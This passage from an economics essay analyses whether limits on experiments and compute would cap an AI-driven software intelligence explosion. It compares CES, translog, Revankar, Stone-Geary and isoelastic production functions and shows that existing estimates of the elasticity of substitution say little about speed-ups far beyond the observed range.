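Whether Davidson's "days or weeks" is plausible depends on why σ is low in the short run. Jones offers two explanations and finds them equally acceptable. One is the search for techniques. The other is that a producer can choose any mix of inputs before building a machine but can't change it afterwards. If the second is right, substitution has to wait for new machines, and fast thinking would shorten the wait only a little. But computing hardware is unusually flexible, since researchers can switch it to a different kind of experiment by changing the software.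 Davidson's claim is therefore more plausible for AI research than for a field in which reorganising means building new laboratories.

Even in AI research, searching for techniques is a form of research. In the model, drawing a technique from the hat takes no resources and its quality is known at once, but real researchers usually have to try a method before they can tell whether it works. Suppose human researchers would need twenty years to reorganise a field. With a million times more thinking and no more experiments, the reorganisation takes about a week if the search has a σ of one. If ρ for the search is −0.2, it takes ten months, and if ρ is −0.4, it takes three and a half years. Cutting twenty years to a couple of weeks therefore requires assuming that thinking substitutes well for experiments in the search, which is close to what the argument is supposed to show.

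Davidson could reply that the search for new methods might rely less on experiments than other research does. Some changes follow from reasoning alone, and AI researchers could compare others using small runs or the records of old ones. The reply may well be right about the first few changes.

Incentives could also steer the search away from unfamiliar methods. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas, where distant combinations are harder to achieve but worth more. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious as they automate more of their research. Under some conditions, this reverses once automation passes a threshold, because rivals then innovate so quickly that no breakthrough stays profitable for long, and firms go back to small improvements. The real-world evidence the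 paper cites is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied narrowed by almost 5 percent. But Hill and Stein found that basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### The strongest link

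Davidson's second argument doesn't require new techniques to come from any particular distribution. In a CES function with σ below one, the scarcest input limits progress. But there may be several routes to much better AI, and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments or design far better ones. They might also improve the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, or set up a data flywheel, in which each model helps produce training data for the next. Forethought concludes that compute bottlenecks prevent an explosion only if they hold back every route, and that developers will end up on the route with the most favourable ρ.

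Estimates of substitution can miss research routes that nobody uses yet. For example, the main route might have ρ = −0.4, while a neglected one has ρ = 0 but would deliver only 1 percent as much progress at today's mix of inputs. No developer would use the neglected route today, so it would not show up in data from AI companies. As cognitive labour grows and experiments stay fixed, the main route levels off below 5.7 times today's pace, while the neglected one grows with the square root of cognitive labour. The neglected route overtakes the main one after a 310,000-fold increase in cognitive labour, and after a millionfold increase it delivers ten times today's pace.

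The same arithmetic shows that the route with the best ρ doesn't always produce the most progress. If the neglected route delivered only a thousandth of today's progress, it would not catch up until cognitive labour had grown about 32 million-fold. And if its ρ were −0.2, its output could never exceed 32 times its present level, so if it started at 1 percent of today's pace, it would never reach a third of that pace. A forecaster therefore needs to know how productive each alternative is now as well as how well it would scale, and Davidson's list gives neither.

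The routes on the list may also share a bottleneck, which is the need to run experiments. Better-designed experiments still have to be run, and developers have to check that an extrapolation from small runs holds in large ones. Scaffolding seems the most independent route, though it may yield one large improvement and then no more.

Davidson mentions an extreme case, which probably comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI systems could simulate any computational experiment by working through a neural network's calculations in thought. If so, a ceiling on output can't be literally correct in the limit. Davidson calls this a toy example that would not be feasible in practice. On a fixed stock of hardware, the substitution would use more computing power than it saved, because AI systems also run on computers, and a model that works through a calculation in words uses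 far more computing power than a computer that performs it directly.

### Factor shares and the Industrial Revolution

The best-known evidence for a long-run σ of one is that labour's share of income has been roughly constant in industrial economies while capital per worker has grown enormously. Nicholas Kaldor identified this pattern in 1957, and Trammell and Korinek call it "remarkably robust". A Cobb-Douglas function would produce it, but they also show how the share can stay constant with σ below one. When workers are the scarce input, the most profitable inventions are those that make workers more productive, and if all technical progress is of that kind, output, capital and effective labour grow together. A constant share is consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for a software explosion because, under the second explanation, the economy escaped its bottleneck by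 making the scarce input more productive, without any change in σ.

Capital's share isn't very constant, either. Jones reports that it rose from about 32 to 40 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between the early 1980s and the end of the 1990s. Of 35 US industries, 22 had a significant trend in capital's share of at least 0.1 percentage points a year. In American agriculture, the share rose from about 25 percent in 1960 to over 40 percent in 1996, while in motor vehicles it fell from 41 to 22 percent. Jones reads these movements as short-run effects around a Cobb-Douglas long run. If that is right, the short run can last for decades, which counts against expecting quick reorganisation.

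In the US data that Jones and Tonetti use, labour's share has since fallen, although capital became more abundant. This looks like evidence that σ is above one, but automation would also lower labour's share.

At 2 percent a year, output per person grows twelvefold in 125 years, the longest stretch of steady growth in the data. If capital per worker grew at about the same rate, it doubled fewer than four times in that period, while a millionfold change in the input mix would take twenty doublings.

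The Industrial Revolution is a more dramatic example. Between 1600 and 1800, towns and small-scale manufacturing grew in Britain, but they depended on a fixed supply of land for food, animal feed and much of their fuel. Steam engines and coal loosened that constraint, and growth accelerated. If land had remained an essential complement, landowners should have taken an ever larger share of income as everything else grew. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not appreciably rising. Someone who had estimated σ between land and labour in 1700 and extrapolated it would have badly underestimated what was possible.

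That does support the reorganisation view, but the parallel with AI research is loose. The new manufacturing sector had been growing for about two centuries before steam transformed it. The escape also came largely from coal, a new physical input, rather than from applying vastly more labour to the same land. The equivalent in AI research would be a cheap new source of experimental evidence.

### Automation with σ unchanged

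Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have since explored a different way past bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which modelled output becomes infinite. They add that the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

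Automation raises the ceiling, α^(1/ρ), without raising σ. As machines take over tasks, fewer tasks need scarce people, so α, the weight on the scarce input, falls while ρ stays the same. Reorganisation instead raises σ by moving ρ towards zero.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to AI research with σ fixed below one. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could produce alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times human-only output when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at 90 percent, and 130,000 times at 99 percent. Output has a ceiling at every moment, but growth can still explode if the ceiling keeps rising quickly enough.

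Tadepalli finds two conditions for an explosion. First, the ceiling has to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimate is 3.45 doublings, a number proportional to 1/(1−σ), so it would still be about 1.9 if σ were 0.3, and about 1.3 if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Second, the amount of AI labour that the existing hardware can supply also has to more than double. The estimate here is only 1.07 doublings, and it doesn't depend on σ. On these estimates, σ between research tasks does not determine whether an explosion happens. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli gets an explosion in 49 percent of simulations.

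Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out what experiments need. Davidson and colleagues let a growing economy finance more research, so the resources for research can grow. Neither result shows that abundant thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments.

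## The case for an elasticity that changes with the input mix

If a laboratory chooses from a finite stock of techniques, its σ starts near one and falls to zero once it has no better technique to switch to. The first two views replace a path like this with a single number and differ on whether that number is nearer 0.7 or 1, while the third view is that no single number is enough.

In standard economic theory, more of an input must raise output, each extra unit must add less than the one before, and doubling every input usually doubles output. The first two requirements concern the first and second derivatives of output. An economist can calculate σ at any mix from output and those two derivatives, but how σ changes from one mix to the next depends on the third derivative, which the standard assumptions do not restrict. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production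 Functions*, use this freedom to build a family of functions in which σ varies.

There is some evidence that σ varies, but sources differ on how. Chilarescu (2021), *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one*, cites a 1965 comparison of countries by Wise and Yeh, in which σ first rose above one and then fell below it as capital accumulated faster than labour. Chilarescu also cites Duffy and Papageorgiou's finding that σ is generally above one in richer countries and below one in poorer ones, and quotes Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, who think it natural that σ was well below one in the eighteenth century and has since risen above it, because high-tech economies have more uses for capital.

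### From a path of σ to a speed-up

A forecaster can work out what a changing σ implies from today's cost shares and a path for σ, without a new production function. Let x be the input ratio and s be cognitive labour's cost share, with the experimental input held fixed.

For a cost-minimising laboratory to use 1 percent more cognitive labour per experiment, the relative price of cognitive labour has to fall by 1/σ percent. Spending on cognitive labour relative to spending on experiments, s/(1−s), therefore changes by 1 − 1/σ percent, which is the same as (σ−1)/σ. Since s/(1−s) is the odds form of the share, its logarithm is called the log-odds. The other fact needed is that 1 percent more cognitive labour raises output by s percent. Together they give

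d ln[s/(1−s)] = [(σ−1)/σ] × d ln x

d ln Y = s × d ln x

The first equation gives the cost share as the ratio rises, and the second integrates that share to give the logarithm of output. Growiec and Muck construct their functions in an equivalent way, deriving the slope of the isoquant from σ and then output from the slope.

Suppose cognitive labour's share is 50 percent today and σ is 0.7 over the first tenfold rise in the input ratio. The ratio of cognitive labour's share to the remaining share falls from 1 to 10^(−0.43), or 0.37, so cognitive labour's share falls to 27 percent. Its share averages 38 percent over the rise, on a logarithmic scale, so output grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4.

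That leaves a 100,000-fold rise to reach a millionfold increase. If σ becomes one, the share stays at 27 percent and output grows by another factor of 100,000^0.27, or about 23. For any other constant σ over that range, the factor is [0.73 + 0.27 × 100,000^ρ]^(1/ρ), which is a CES function that starts from the new cost shares.

| σ after the first tenfold rise | Cognitive labour's share at a millionfold | Output at a millionfold |
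|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | almost 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 55 |
| 1.3 | 84% | 1,800 |

An economist with perfect data on the whole of the first tenfold rise would have exactly the same data in all four cases.

The timing of the change matters as much as its size. If σ stays at 0.7 until cognitive labour has grown a thousandfold and only then rises to 1.3, output is 9.6 times today's when cognitive labour has grown a millionfold, compared with 1,800 times under the earlier change. Cognitive labour's share has fallen to 5 percent by the thousandfold point, and even with a high σ it recovers only after much more growth in cognitive labour. Anyone who expects substitution to become easy eventually also has to say at what input ratio, because a late change adds little to output within the range that forecasters discuss.

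### Formulas in which σ varies

Most economists who want σ to vary choose a formula that makes it vary. Each formula below determines how σ changes as the input ratio grows.

In 1971 Nagesh Revankar published a function in which σ is a straight line in the input ratio. With cognitive labour on top of the ratio, it is

Y = A L^a (K + bL)^(1−a), with σ = 1 + (b/a)x

If b is positive, σ grows without limit, as Chilarescu (2021) notes with regret. If b is negative, σ falls steadily and reaches zero at a finite ratio. If σ is 0.7 today, then σ = 1 − 0.3x, which reaches zero once cognitive labour has grown 3.3-fold. Output peaks there at 1.5 times today's level. We can interpret the formula in this case as meaning that each unit of cognitive labour ties up 0.18 units of experimental input before it produces anything, much as a researcher needs a bench. Beyond the peak, it would be better to leave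 new researchers idle, because the equipment they tied up would produce more without them.

Swapping the two inputs gives a Stone-Geary function, Y = A K^a (L − cK)^(1−a). Every experiment needs a minimum amount of thinking, c, to set it up and interpret it, and only thinking above that minimum can replace experiments. If σ is 0.7 today, then σ = 1 − 0.3/x, where x is the ratio of thinking to experiments relative to today's, so σ rises towards one as x grows. Output has no ceiling, and with a millionfold increase in thinking it is about 320 times today's.

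So the same algebra yields a maximum of 1.5 or a speed-up of 320, depending on which input has the minimum requirement. Economists usually define the ratio as capital divided by labour. A forecaster who followed that convention, treating experiments as capital, would get 320 without having considered whether AI researchers need a minimum amount of experimental capacity.

The translog function makes the logarithm of output a quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs. With constant returns and a fixed experimental input, it reduces to

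ln Y = s₀ ln x + ½ b (ln x)², with s = s₀ + b ln x

Because the cost share is now linear in the logarithm of the ratio, it eventually leaves the range between zero and one. With σ at 0.7 today, b is −0.107 and the share reaches zero after a 106-fold rise in the ratio, when output is 3.2 times today's. Beyond that point, the formula implies that raising the ratio further reduces output. After a millionfold rise, research would run at 4 percent of today's pace. If σ is 1.3 today, the isoquants stop being convex after about a 2,000-fold rise, which violates the requirement of diminishing returns.

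Growiec and Muck describe the translog as a local approximation, and economists who use it that way know it can fail elsewhere. Perroni and Rutherford (1996), in *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms*, measured how far the approximation holds. They set up cost functions with three inputs, gave them known elasticities at one set of prices, and checked them at 325 other price combinations. With equal cost shares and a largest elasticity of 0.5, the translog met the basic economic requirements over only 25 percent of the price range on average. Its elasticities stayed close to their starting values over at most 13 percent of the range, depending on how closeness was measured.

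A nested form of the CES function passed the first test everywhere, and Perroni and Rutherford recommend it for models that must cover a wide range of prices. But a function that behaves well everywhere can still be wrong. They acknowledge that modellers usually have to extrapolate from only local information, and that choosing a CES function implies a "specific set of conjectures" about how curvature changes away from the starting point.

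Growiec and Muck's isoelastic family avoids the translog's worst problem, although some versions still become undefined at extreme ratios. The CES function generalises the Cobb-Douglas function by letting cost shares vary while σ stays constant. The isoelastic family takes the next step and lets σ vary at a constant rate. In its simplest version

σ = σ₀ x^ψ

where σ₀ is today's elasticity and ψ is the percentage change in σ when the input ratio rises by 1 percent. If ψ is zero, this is the CES function again. If ψ is positive, σ eventually passes one and keeps rising, and cognitive labour's share approaches 100 percent. If ψ is negative, σ falls towards zero and output has a ceiling. In five other versions, σ depends on quantities such as relative cost shares or the slope of the isoquant.

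The following table starts every formula from the same place, with σ at 0.7 and equal cost shares. Output is a multiple of today's.

| Formula | σ at extreme ratios | Twice the cognitive labour | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.7 | 1.38 | 5.0 |
| Revankar (minimum experimental input per researcher) | zero at 3.3-fold | 1.36 | 1.5, with the surplus idle |
| Stone-Geary (minimum thinking per experiment) | approaches 1 | 1.39 | 320 |
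| Translog | zero at 106-fold | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| Isoelastic, ψ = −0.1 | approaches 0 | 1.38 | 2.8 |
| Isoelastic, ψ = +0.1 | grows without limit | 1.38 | 2,200 |

After a doubling, all six are within 2 percent of one another.

Of these formulas, only the isoelastic one has more free parameters than CES when there are two inputs and constant returns. An economist who uses one of the others measures σ and the cost shares at one mix. Those measurements determine Revankar's b or the Stone-Geary minimum, and the formula then gives σ at every other mix. The isoelastic formula adds a parameter, ψ, that those measurements don't determine. So does the more general linear formula for σ that Ryuzo Sato and Ronald Hoffman studied in 1968, in which both the intercept and the slope are free. To estimate either extra parameter, an economist needs to observe how σ changes, which takes data over a wider range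 of mixes than estimating σ does.

In the version of the isoelastic function above, σ must always rise with the input ratio or always fall, so the function can't represent the rise and fall that Wise and Yeh reported. Joining CES functions with different values of σ end to end would allow this pattern. The worked example with a break after the first tenfold rise is a simple case.

### Essential inputs and the behaviour of σ in the limit

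Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether an economy could survive the exhaustion of oil and minerals. As a resource runs down, the ratio of capital to the resource rises without limit. Whether the resource is essential depends on how easily capital can replace it in that limit. *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (Dasgupta and Heal 1985, first published in 1979) is the classic treatment and builds on their 1974 paper.

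The reasoning behind the ceiling on research also applies to oil. If σ is constant and below one, the output from each barrel of oil has a maximum, however much capital the economy uses with it. A finite stock of oil can then produce only a finite total output over all future time, so without technical progress consumption must eventually fall to zero. If σ is above one, the economy can produce without oil. Sinn (1981) credits Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz with showing that consumption can then stay constant forever despite the depletion.

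If σ can vary, we can't tell from its value at ordinary input ratios whether oil is essential. Oil could still be essential to an economy with a σ of 2 today if σ fell to 0.5 when oil became very scarce. Past estimates of σ are of little help because they come from periods when oil was plentiful.

For AI research, though, forecasters need to know what happens at finite ratios rather than in the limit. A stock of oil shrinks towards zero, so the economy has to pass through every ratio on the way to the limit, whereas the stock of hardware is fixed and the forecasts stop at some finite multiple of today's cognitive labour. If σ falls below one only after a billionfold increase in cognitive labour, experiments are essential in Dasgupta and Heal's sense, but this has no effect on research after a millionfold increase. And in the example where σ rises to 1.3 after a thousandfold increase, experiments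 are inessential in the limit, but research after a millionfold increase is still less than ten times as fast as today.

Some theorists claim that the limit can be determined without data. Growth economists often assume the Inada conditions, which state that an input's marginal product approaches infinity as the quantity of the input approaches zero, and falls to zero as the quantity approaches infinity. Among CES functions, only Cobb-Douglas, where σ equals one, satisfies both conditions. With σ below one, the marginal product of an experiment can never exceed the ceiling, which violates the first condition. With σ above one, an extra unit of thinking always adds at least some minimum amount, which violates the second.

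Barelli and Pessoa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, extend this to other functions. They show that any smooth, strictly concave function lies between two CES functions on each open interval, and conclude that a function satisfying the Inada conditions must behave like Cobb-Douglas at the extremes. If that is right, σ might be 0.7 today but would eventually have to approach 1.

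Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, correct a mistake in the proof and find that the main result survives. But they also show that a function whose σ tends to one need not be Cobb-Douglas in the limit. A later paper by de la Fonteijne, *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, offers a new proof and defends the original conclusion. *Some properties of a production function* (2026) aims to prove that Chilarescu's variable-elasticity function satisfies the Inada conditions for some parameter values.

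The correction by Litina and Palivos matters for forecasts, because σ can approach one while output still has a low ceiling. Suppose that

σ = (1 + ln x)/(3 + ln x)

This elasticity starts at one third, reaches 0.62 after a tenfold rise in x and 0.88 after a millionfold rise, and tends to one. With equal cost shares today, the method above gives cognitive labour a share of 1/[1 + (1 + ln x)²]. Integrating that share over ln x from zero to infinity gives π/4, so output never exceeds e^(π/4), or about 2.2, times today's level. σ keeps rising, but too slowly to stop cognitive labour's share from collapsing. An observer who saw σ climb from 0.33 to 0.88 would probably expect, wrongly, that the bottleneck would disappear.

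Palivos and Karagiannis (2010) show in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth* that if σ ends up above one, capital's marginal product has a floor, which can allow growth to continue without limit. They add that this condition isn't necessary, so some functions have such a floor without meeting it.

The more basic problem is that the Inada conditions assume there is no ceiling. An experiment's marginal product can become infinite only if output per experiment has no maximum, and the ceiling is such a maximum. Anyone who thinks research has a ceiling therefore already rejects the Inada conditions for experiments. Economists adopt these conditions mainly because they make growth models behave well, which is not evidence that they hold in laboratories.

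### An acceleration that starts and then fizzles

Both sides of the dispute over a software intelligence explosion tend to treat σ as constant, either above or below one. Whitfill and Wu also hold it constant in their model. But in an online discussion of that work, Parker Whitfill agreed with a commenter that σ might not be constant, and that this is worrying when a forecast extends over many more orders of magnitude than the data. He suggested that if σ falls over time, there might be "a foom for a bit" (a runaway acceleration) that fizzles once σ drops below one.

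The cost-share method shows how such a scenario could unfold. As in the calculation for Epoch AI's claim, progress accelerates while cognitive labour's cost share exceeds β, the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in software efficiency makes further gains harder. If β is 0.4 and the share today is one half, progress accelerates for as long as the share stays above 0.4.

If σ stays at 0.7, the share falls below 40 percent when software is 2.6 times as efficient as it is today. By then the growth rate of software efficiency has risen by only 5 percent, and most observers would not notice the acceleration.

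If σ is 1.3 until software is a hundred times as efficient as today, and 0.7 afterwards, the share first climbs to 74 percent, at which point software efficiency is growing 2.8 times as fast as today. The share then falls, but from such a high level that it doesn't drop below 40 percent until software is about 3,100 times as efficient as today. Growth peaks at that point, at around five times today's rate, and slows to 1.5 times today's rate by the time efficiency has risen a millionfold.

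In this example, software efficiency is about thirty times higher when the acceleration fizzles out than when the fall in σ that causes the fizzle occurs. Whitfill's remark is right about the order of events, but the acceleration does not end at the moment σ falls below one. A sharper fall would end it sooner. If σ fell to 0.4 instead of 0.7, the acceleration would end when software efficiency had risen about 270-fold.

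An early acceleration could therefore be misleading. While σ was 1.3, measurements would show that thinking and experiments were substitutes and that cognitive labour's share was growing. A constant-elasticity model fitted to those data would predict an explosion, even if σ later fell. A slow start would be equally misleading. If σ were 0.7 for the first tenfold increase and 1.3 thereafter, progress would begin to slow at 2.6-fold and then accelerate again from about 120-fold.

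### Better fit, but no more reliable extrapolation

Formulas with a varying σ should be fitted to data, like any others. Growiec and Muck did this for the US business sector outside housing, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2013. They rejected a constant σ in favour of each of the six isoelastic versions, at the 10 percent level or better. In most of their estimates, σ stays around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declines. They link the decline to a fall in capital per worker, with workers measured in units that allow for technical progress.

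This is good evidence that σ is not constant, but it is almost useless as a guide to extreme ratios. Over those 65 years, capital per worker in these units varied by no more than about 40 percent. The six versions fit that range almost equally well, and Growiec and Muck say that none is strongly preferred over the others.

Far outside the range, they have little in common. Suppose that cognitive labour plays the part that capital plays in the US estimates, and start from equal cost shares. At a millionfold, the version in which σ depends on relative cost shares gives a speed-up of about 940. The version based on the slope of the isoquant gives about 180,000, and the one based on the input ratio about 230,000. The last of these requires σ to reach nearly 6,000, so nobody should take it seriously as a forecast. (Growiec and Muck never propose extrapolating this far.)

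It is just as unclear whether cognitive labour corresponds to capital or to labour in the US estimates, where σ rises with capital per worker. If AI systems are the workers and experiments and computing power are the capital, abundant cognition means very little capital per worker, and σ falls as AI systems multiply. The version that gave 230,000 then gives a ceiling of 1.8. Treating AI systems as workers seems more natural, but they are also machines that companies accumulate, and we can't tell from the US data which resemblance matters.

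Even the direction in which σ changes depends partly on the method. When Growiec and Muck estimate a single equation, σ falls as capital per worker rises in three of the six versions. They give good reasons to think that those estimates are biased, and the signs agree once they adjust for the quality of labour. Still, the sign of ψ determines whether there is a ceiling in the simplest version, so it is worrying that the estimated sign can depend on how economists measure the quality of American workers.

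Perroni and Rutherford explain that the way curvature changes away from the starting point has little effect on an economist's estimates but can be crucial when a modeller studies a large change. A good fit therefore helps little in forecasting such a change, and an economist who chooses a formula because it fits slightly better can determine the forecast without meaning to.

This objection seems right, but it applies to the CES function too. Holding σ constant fixes ψ at exactly zero, while Growiec and Muck's estimate of ψ for the simplest version has a standard error of 0.3. With a millionfold increase, moving ψ from −0.1 to +0.1 in the earlier table raised output from 2.8 to 2,200 times today's. A forecaster who uses the CES function is just as uncertain about ψ, but that uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula.

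## The case that existing estimates say almost nothing about takeoff

Formulas that give nearly the same output after cognitive labour doubles can differ more than a thousandfold after it increases a millionfold, so forecasts of takeoff may depend very little on data. Several people who model takeoff have made a similar point, including some who use these formulas.

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson treats economists' estimates as only a "weak prior" for AI research. Nobody designed the CES function to cover many orders of magnitude or has tested it over that range, and he believes economists like it more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to the evidence. Whitfill and Wu, who estimate σ from data on AI companies, list the CES form among their simplifying assumptions.

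Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill raised a related worry in 2025 about the standard model of how research turns into new ideas. Chad Jones built the model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and Ho and Whitfill think the model could be badly wrong there. For example, it has no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that enough AI researchers could finish any amount of software progress in five minutes, before a single experiment had run.

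The economist Peter Pedroni agrees "completely" that the CES function is "not appropriate" for the question. The online post that quotes him argues that the function only describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how ideas accumulate. Whitfill and Wu's model already accounts for this by putting a CES function inside an equation for accumulating ideas, but that does not address the objection about extrapolating beyond the historical range of input ratios.

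Economists who study oil and minerals reached a similar position decades ago. *The Possibility of Continuous Growth with Exhaustible Resources* (Petith 2002) reports that they commonly hold that statistical methods cannot establish σ at the very high ratios of capital to resources that the future may bring, because there are no data at those ratios. The paper attributes this view to Dasgupta and Heal, who were fairly hopeful about growth, and to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who was not. Joseph Stiglitz thought that econometricians could settle the question, but only for the next 25 to 100 years.

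### One doubling out of twenty

A typical study covers about one doubling of an input relative to the other. With equal cost shares, output over that range differs by only 2.4 percent between ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0, but after a millionfold increase it differs by a factor of about 180.

This comparison is slightly unfair to economists, who mostly estimate σ from prices instead of output. For a laboratory to choose twice as much thinking per experiment, the relative price of thinking must fall by 50 percent if ρ is 0 and by 62 percent if ρ is −0.4. Cognitive labour's share of costs stays at 50 percent in the first case and drops to 43 percent in the second. A careful study can detect differences of that size, so it can be quite informative about σ near today's mix.

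An estimate from data in which the input ratio doubled would cover only one of the twenty doublings in a millionfold increase. More data of the same kind don't help with the other nineteen. Data from a thousand more factories with the usual mix of workers and machines would make the estimate at that mix more precise, but the forecaster would know no more about a mix that none of them had used.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same dependence on formulas in models of the explosion itself. These models usually make the speed of progress proportional to a power of AI's current ability, A^r. If r is above one, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the speed is A × log(A), ability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. Modellers who assume the power formula will see this intermediate growth as a rare exception, but according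 to Ord, that impression comes mostly from the formula they chose.

A variant of Ord's example shows that data would help very little. In two models, ability, A, starts at 1. Its annual growth rate is A^0.1 in the first model and 1 + 0.1 ln(A) in the second. When ability has doubled, the two growth rates differ by only 0.2 percent. Yet in the first model, ability becomes infinite after exactly ten years. In the second, it has by then reached about 29 million times its starting level, and it keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

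### What survives without a formula

A forecaster who distrusts every formula can still use the requirements that most of them share. Let x be the input ratio and Y output, both equal to 1 today, with the experimental input fixed. With equal cost shares, the slope of output at today's mix is 0.5. Diminishing marginal products mean that the slope never gets steeper. Output therefore stays on or below a straight line:

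Y ≤ 1 + 0.5(x − 1)

At a millionfold increase, the right-hand side gives an upper limit of about 500,000. The lower limit is 1, since extra thinking does not reduce output. Research would reach the top of this range if thinking and experiments were perfect substitutes, and would stay near the bottom if laboratories already had almost all the thinking they could use.

Assuming that σ never exceeds one lowers the top a great deal. Cognitive labour's cost share then never rises above today's 50 percent as x grows, so each further percent of cognitive labour adds at most half a percent to output:

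Y ≤ x^0.5

The limit at a millionfold is now 1,000, the Cobb-Douglas result. This derivation doesn't require σ to be constant.

By the same reasoning, if σ stays between any two values throughout, output ends up between the CES results for those values. This is because a lower σ makes cognitive labour's share fall faster, and output grows in proportion to that share. For the range that Knoblach and colleagues give for the US economy, 0.45 to 0.87, the results are 1.8 and 46. This is probably the most defensible way to apply the published estimates to takeoff, because it replaces a constant σ with the much weaker assumption that σ stays within the range economists have observed. But it still assumes that σ stays in that range over nineteen doublings for which there is no data.

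The following table shows how much a forecaster would gain from perfect measurements. We assume that σ is exactly 0.7 over some initial range and impose only the general requirements beyond that range. The figures are output after a millionfold increase, as a multiple of today's output.

| Range over which σ is known | Lowest | Highest | Highest if σ never exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only today's cost shares | 1.0 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
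| First doubling | 1.4 | 290,000 | 370 |
| First tenfold rise | 2.4 | 65,000 | 55 |
| First thousandfold rise | 4.5 | 225 | 6.3 |

Knowing σ exactly over the first doubling, which is about what the best existing study could provide, still leaves a range of more than five orders of magnitude. Assuming that σ never exceeds one lowers the upper limit 500-fold without any measurement. Measuring σ over the first doubling then lowers that limit by a further factor of 2.7. A forecast of a low ceiling based on a factory estimate therefore depends mainly on the assumption.

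Measurements over a wider range would be much more informative. Knowing σ for ten of the twenty doublings would nearly settle the question for anyone who accepted the assumption, and would rule out the most extreme speed-ups even for those who didn't.

### Terms too small to measure

The limits above are worth taking seriously, even though the formulas that reach them are odd. Adding one term to an ordinary formula can move its predictions a long way within those limits, even when the term is too small for any existing study to detect. In Ord's example from biology, a growing population closely follows an exponential curve at first, but the true equation has another term for effects such as overcrowding, which starts out tiny and eventually dominates.

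Suppose research follows the CES function with ρ = −0.4, but thinking alone can also produce a little progress without experiments. Each unit of cognitive labour adds 0.0001 to output through this extra term, and today's output is about 1. If cognitive labour doubles, the extra term adds 0.0002 to an output of 1.38 and raises the elasticity of substitution, σ, by about 0.02 percent. If cognitive labour increases a millionfold, the term adds 100, so research runs at 106 times today's pace instead of 5.6 times.

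The warning signs would come late. At a thousandfold increase, the extra term contributes 0.1 to an output of about 5, so an observer would see research levelling off just as the simple formula predicts. Soon afterwards, at about 1,200-fold, σ passes one, when the term still supplies less than 3 percent of output. The term overtakes everything else at about 55,000-fold.

Greenblatt's thought experiment, in which AI systems simulate test runs purely by thinking, implies such a term, but one much smaller than 0.0001. A model with a trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion operations for each word it produces. If it needed ten words to carry out one multiplication, it would use 20 trillion operations to replace one. Suppose also that thinking and experiments use equal amounts of computing power today. A million times more thinking could then simulate about one twenty-millionth of today's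 experiments, which is too little to noticeably change the forecast for a millionfold increase.

Pure theory is a better candidate. AI researchers might predict the result of a test run without performing it, or extract new findings from the records of old runs. It would be surprising if such work produced less than a ten-thousandth of today's progress. The stronger assumption is that its output keeps growing in proportion to the amount of thinking. If a millionfold increase in theoretical work produced only a thousand times as much theory, the extra term would add 0.1 instead of 100, which is too little to notice.

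A small term can do just as much in the other direction. Suppose thinking and experiments combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, so that the forecast for a millionfold increase is 1,000. Research also needs a third input, M, which accounts for 0.1 percent of costs and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 with everything else, so that ρ is −3:

Y = [0.999 × (√(KL))^(−3) + 0.001 × M^(−3)]^(−1/3)

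With K and M fixed at 1, the first term vanishes as L grows, and output approaches 0.001^(−1/3), which is 10. Doubling cognitive labour raises output to 1.413 times today's level, compared with 1.414 under the Cobb-Douglas function alone. Output is 1 percent below the Cobb-Douglas value after a tenfold rise in cognitive labour and 21 percent below it after a hundredfold rise. After a millionfold rise, the fixed M reduces the speed-up from 1,000 to 10.

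M might be a rare reagent in a biology laboratory, or the handful of people who approve large test runs at an AI company. Most economists would reasonably leave such an input out of their equations because its cost is negligible. But low cost alone doesn't make an input a severe constraint. If M had an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.25, it would cap output at 1,000, and output at a millionfold increase would be 500.

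M's share of costs would also rise noticeably before M became the main limit on output, from 0.1 percent to 3 percent after a tenfold increase in cognitive labour, and to 50 percent after a hundredfold increase. A company that saw this would try hard to get more M. The cap therefore applies only if M is very hard both to replace and to expand, which is plausible for some inputs (perhaps a legal approval) but not for most.

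### More researchers or better ones

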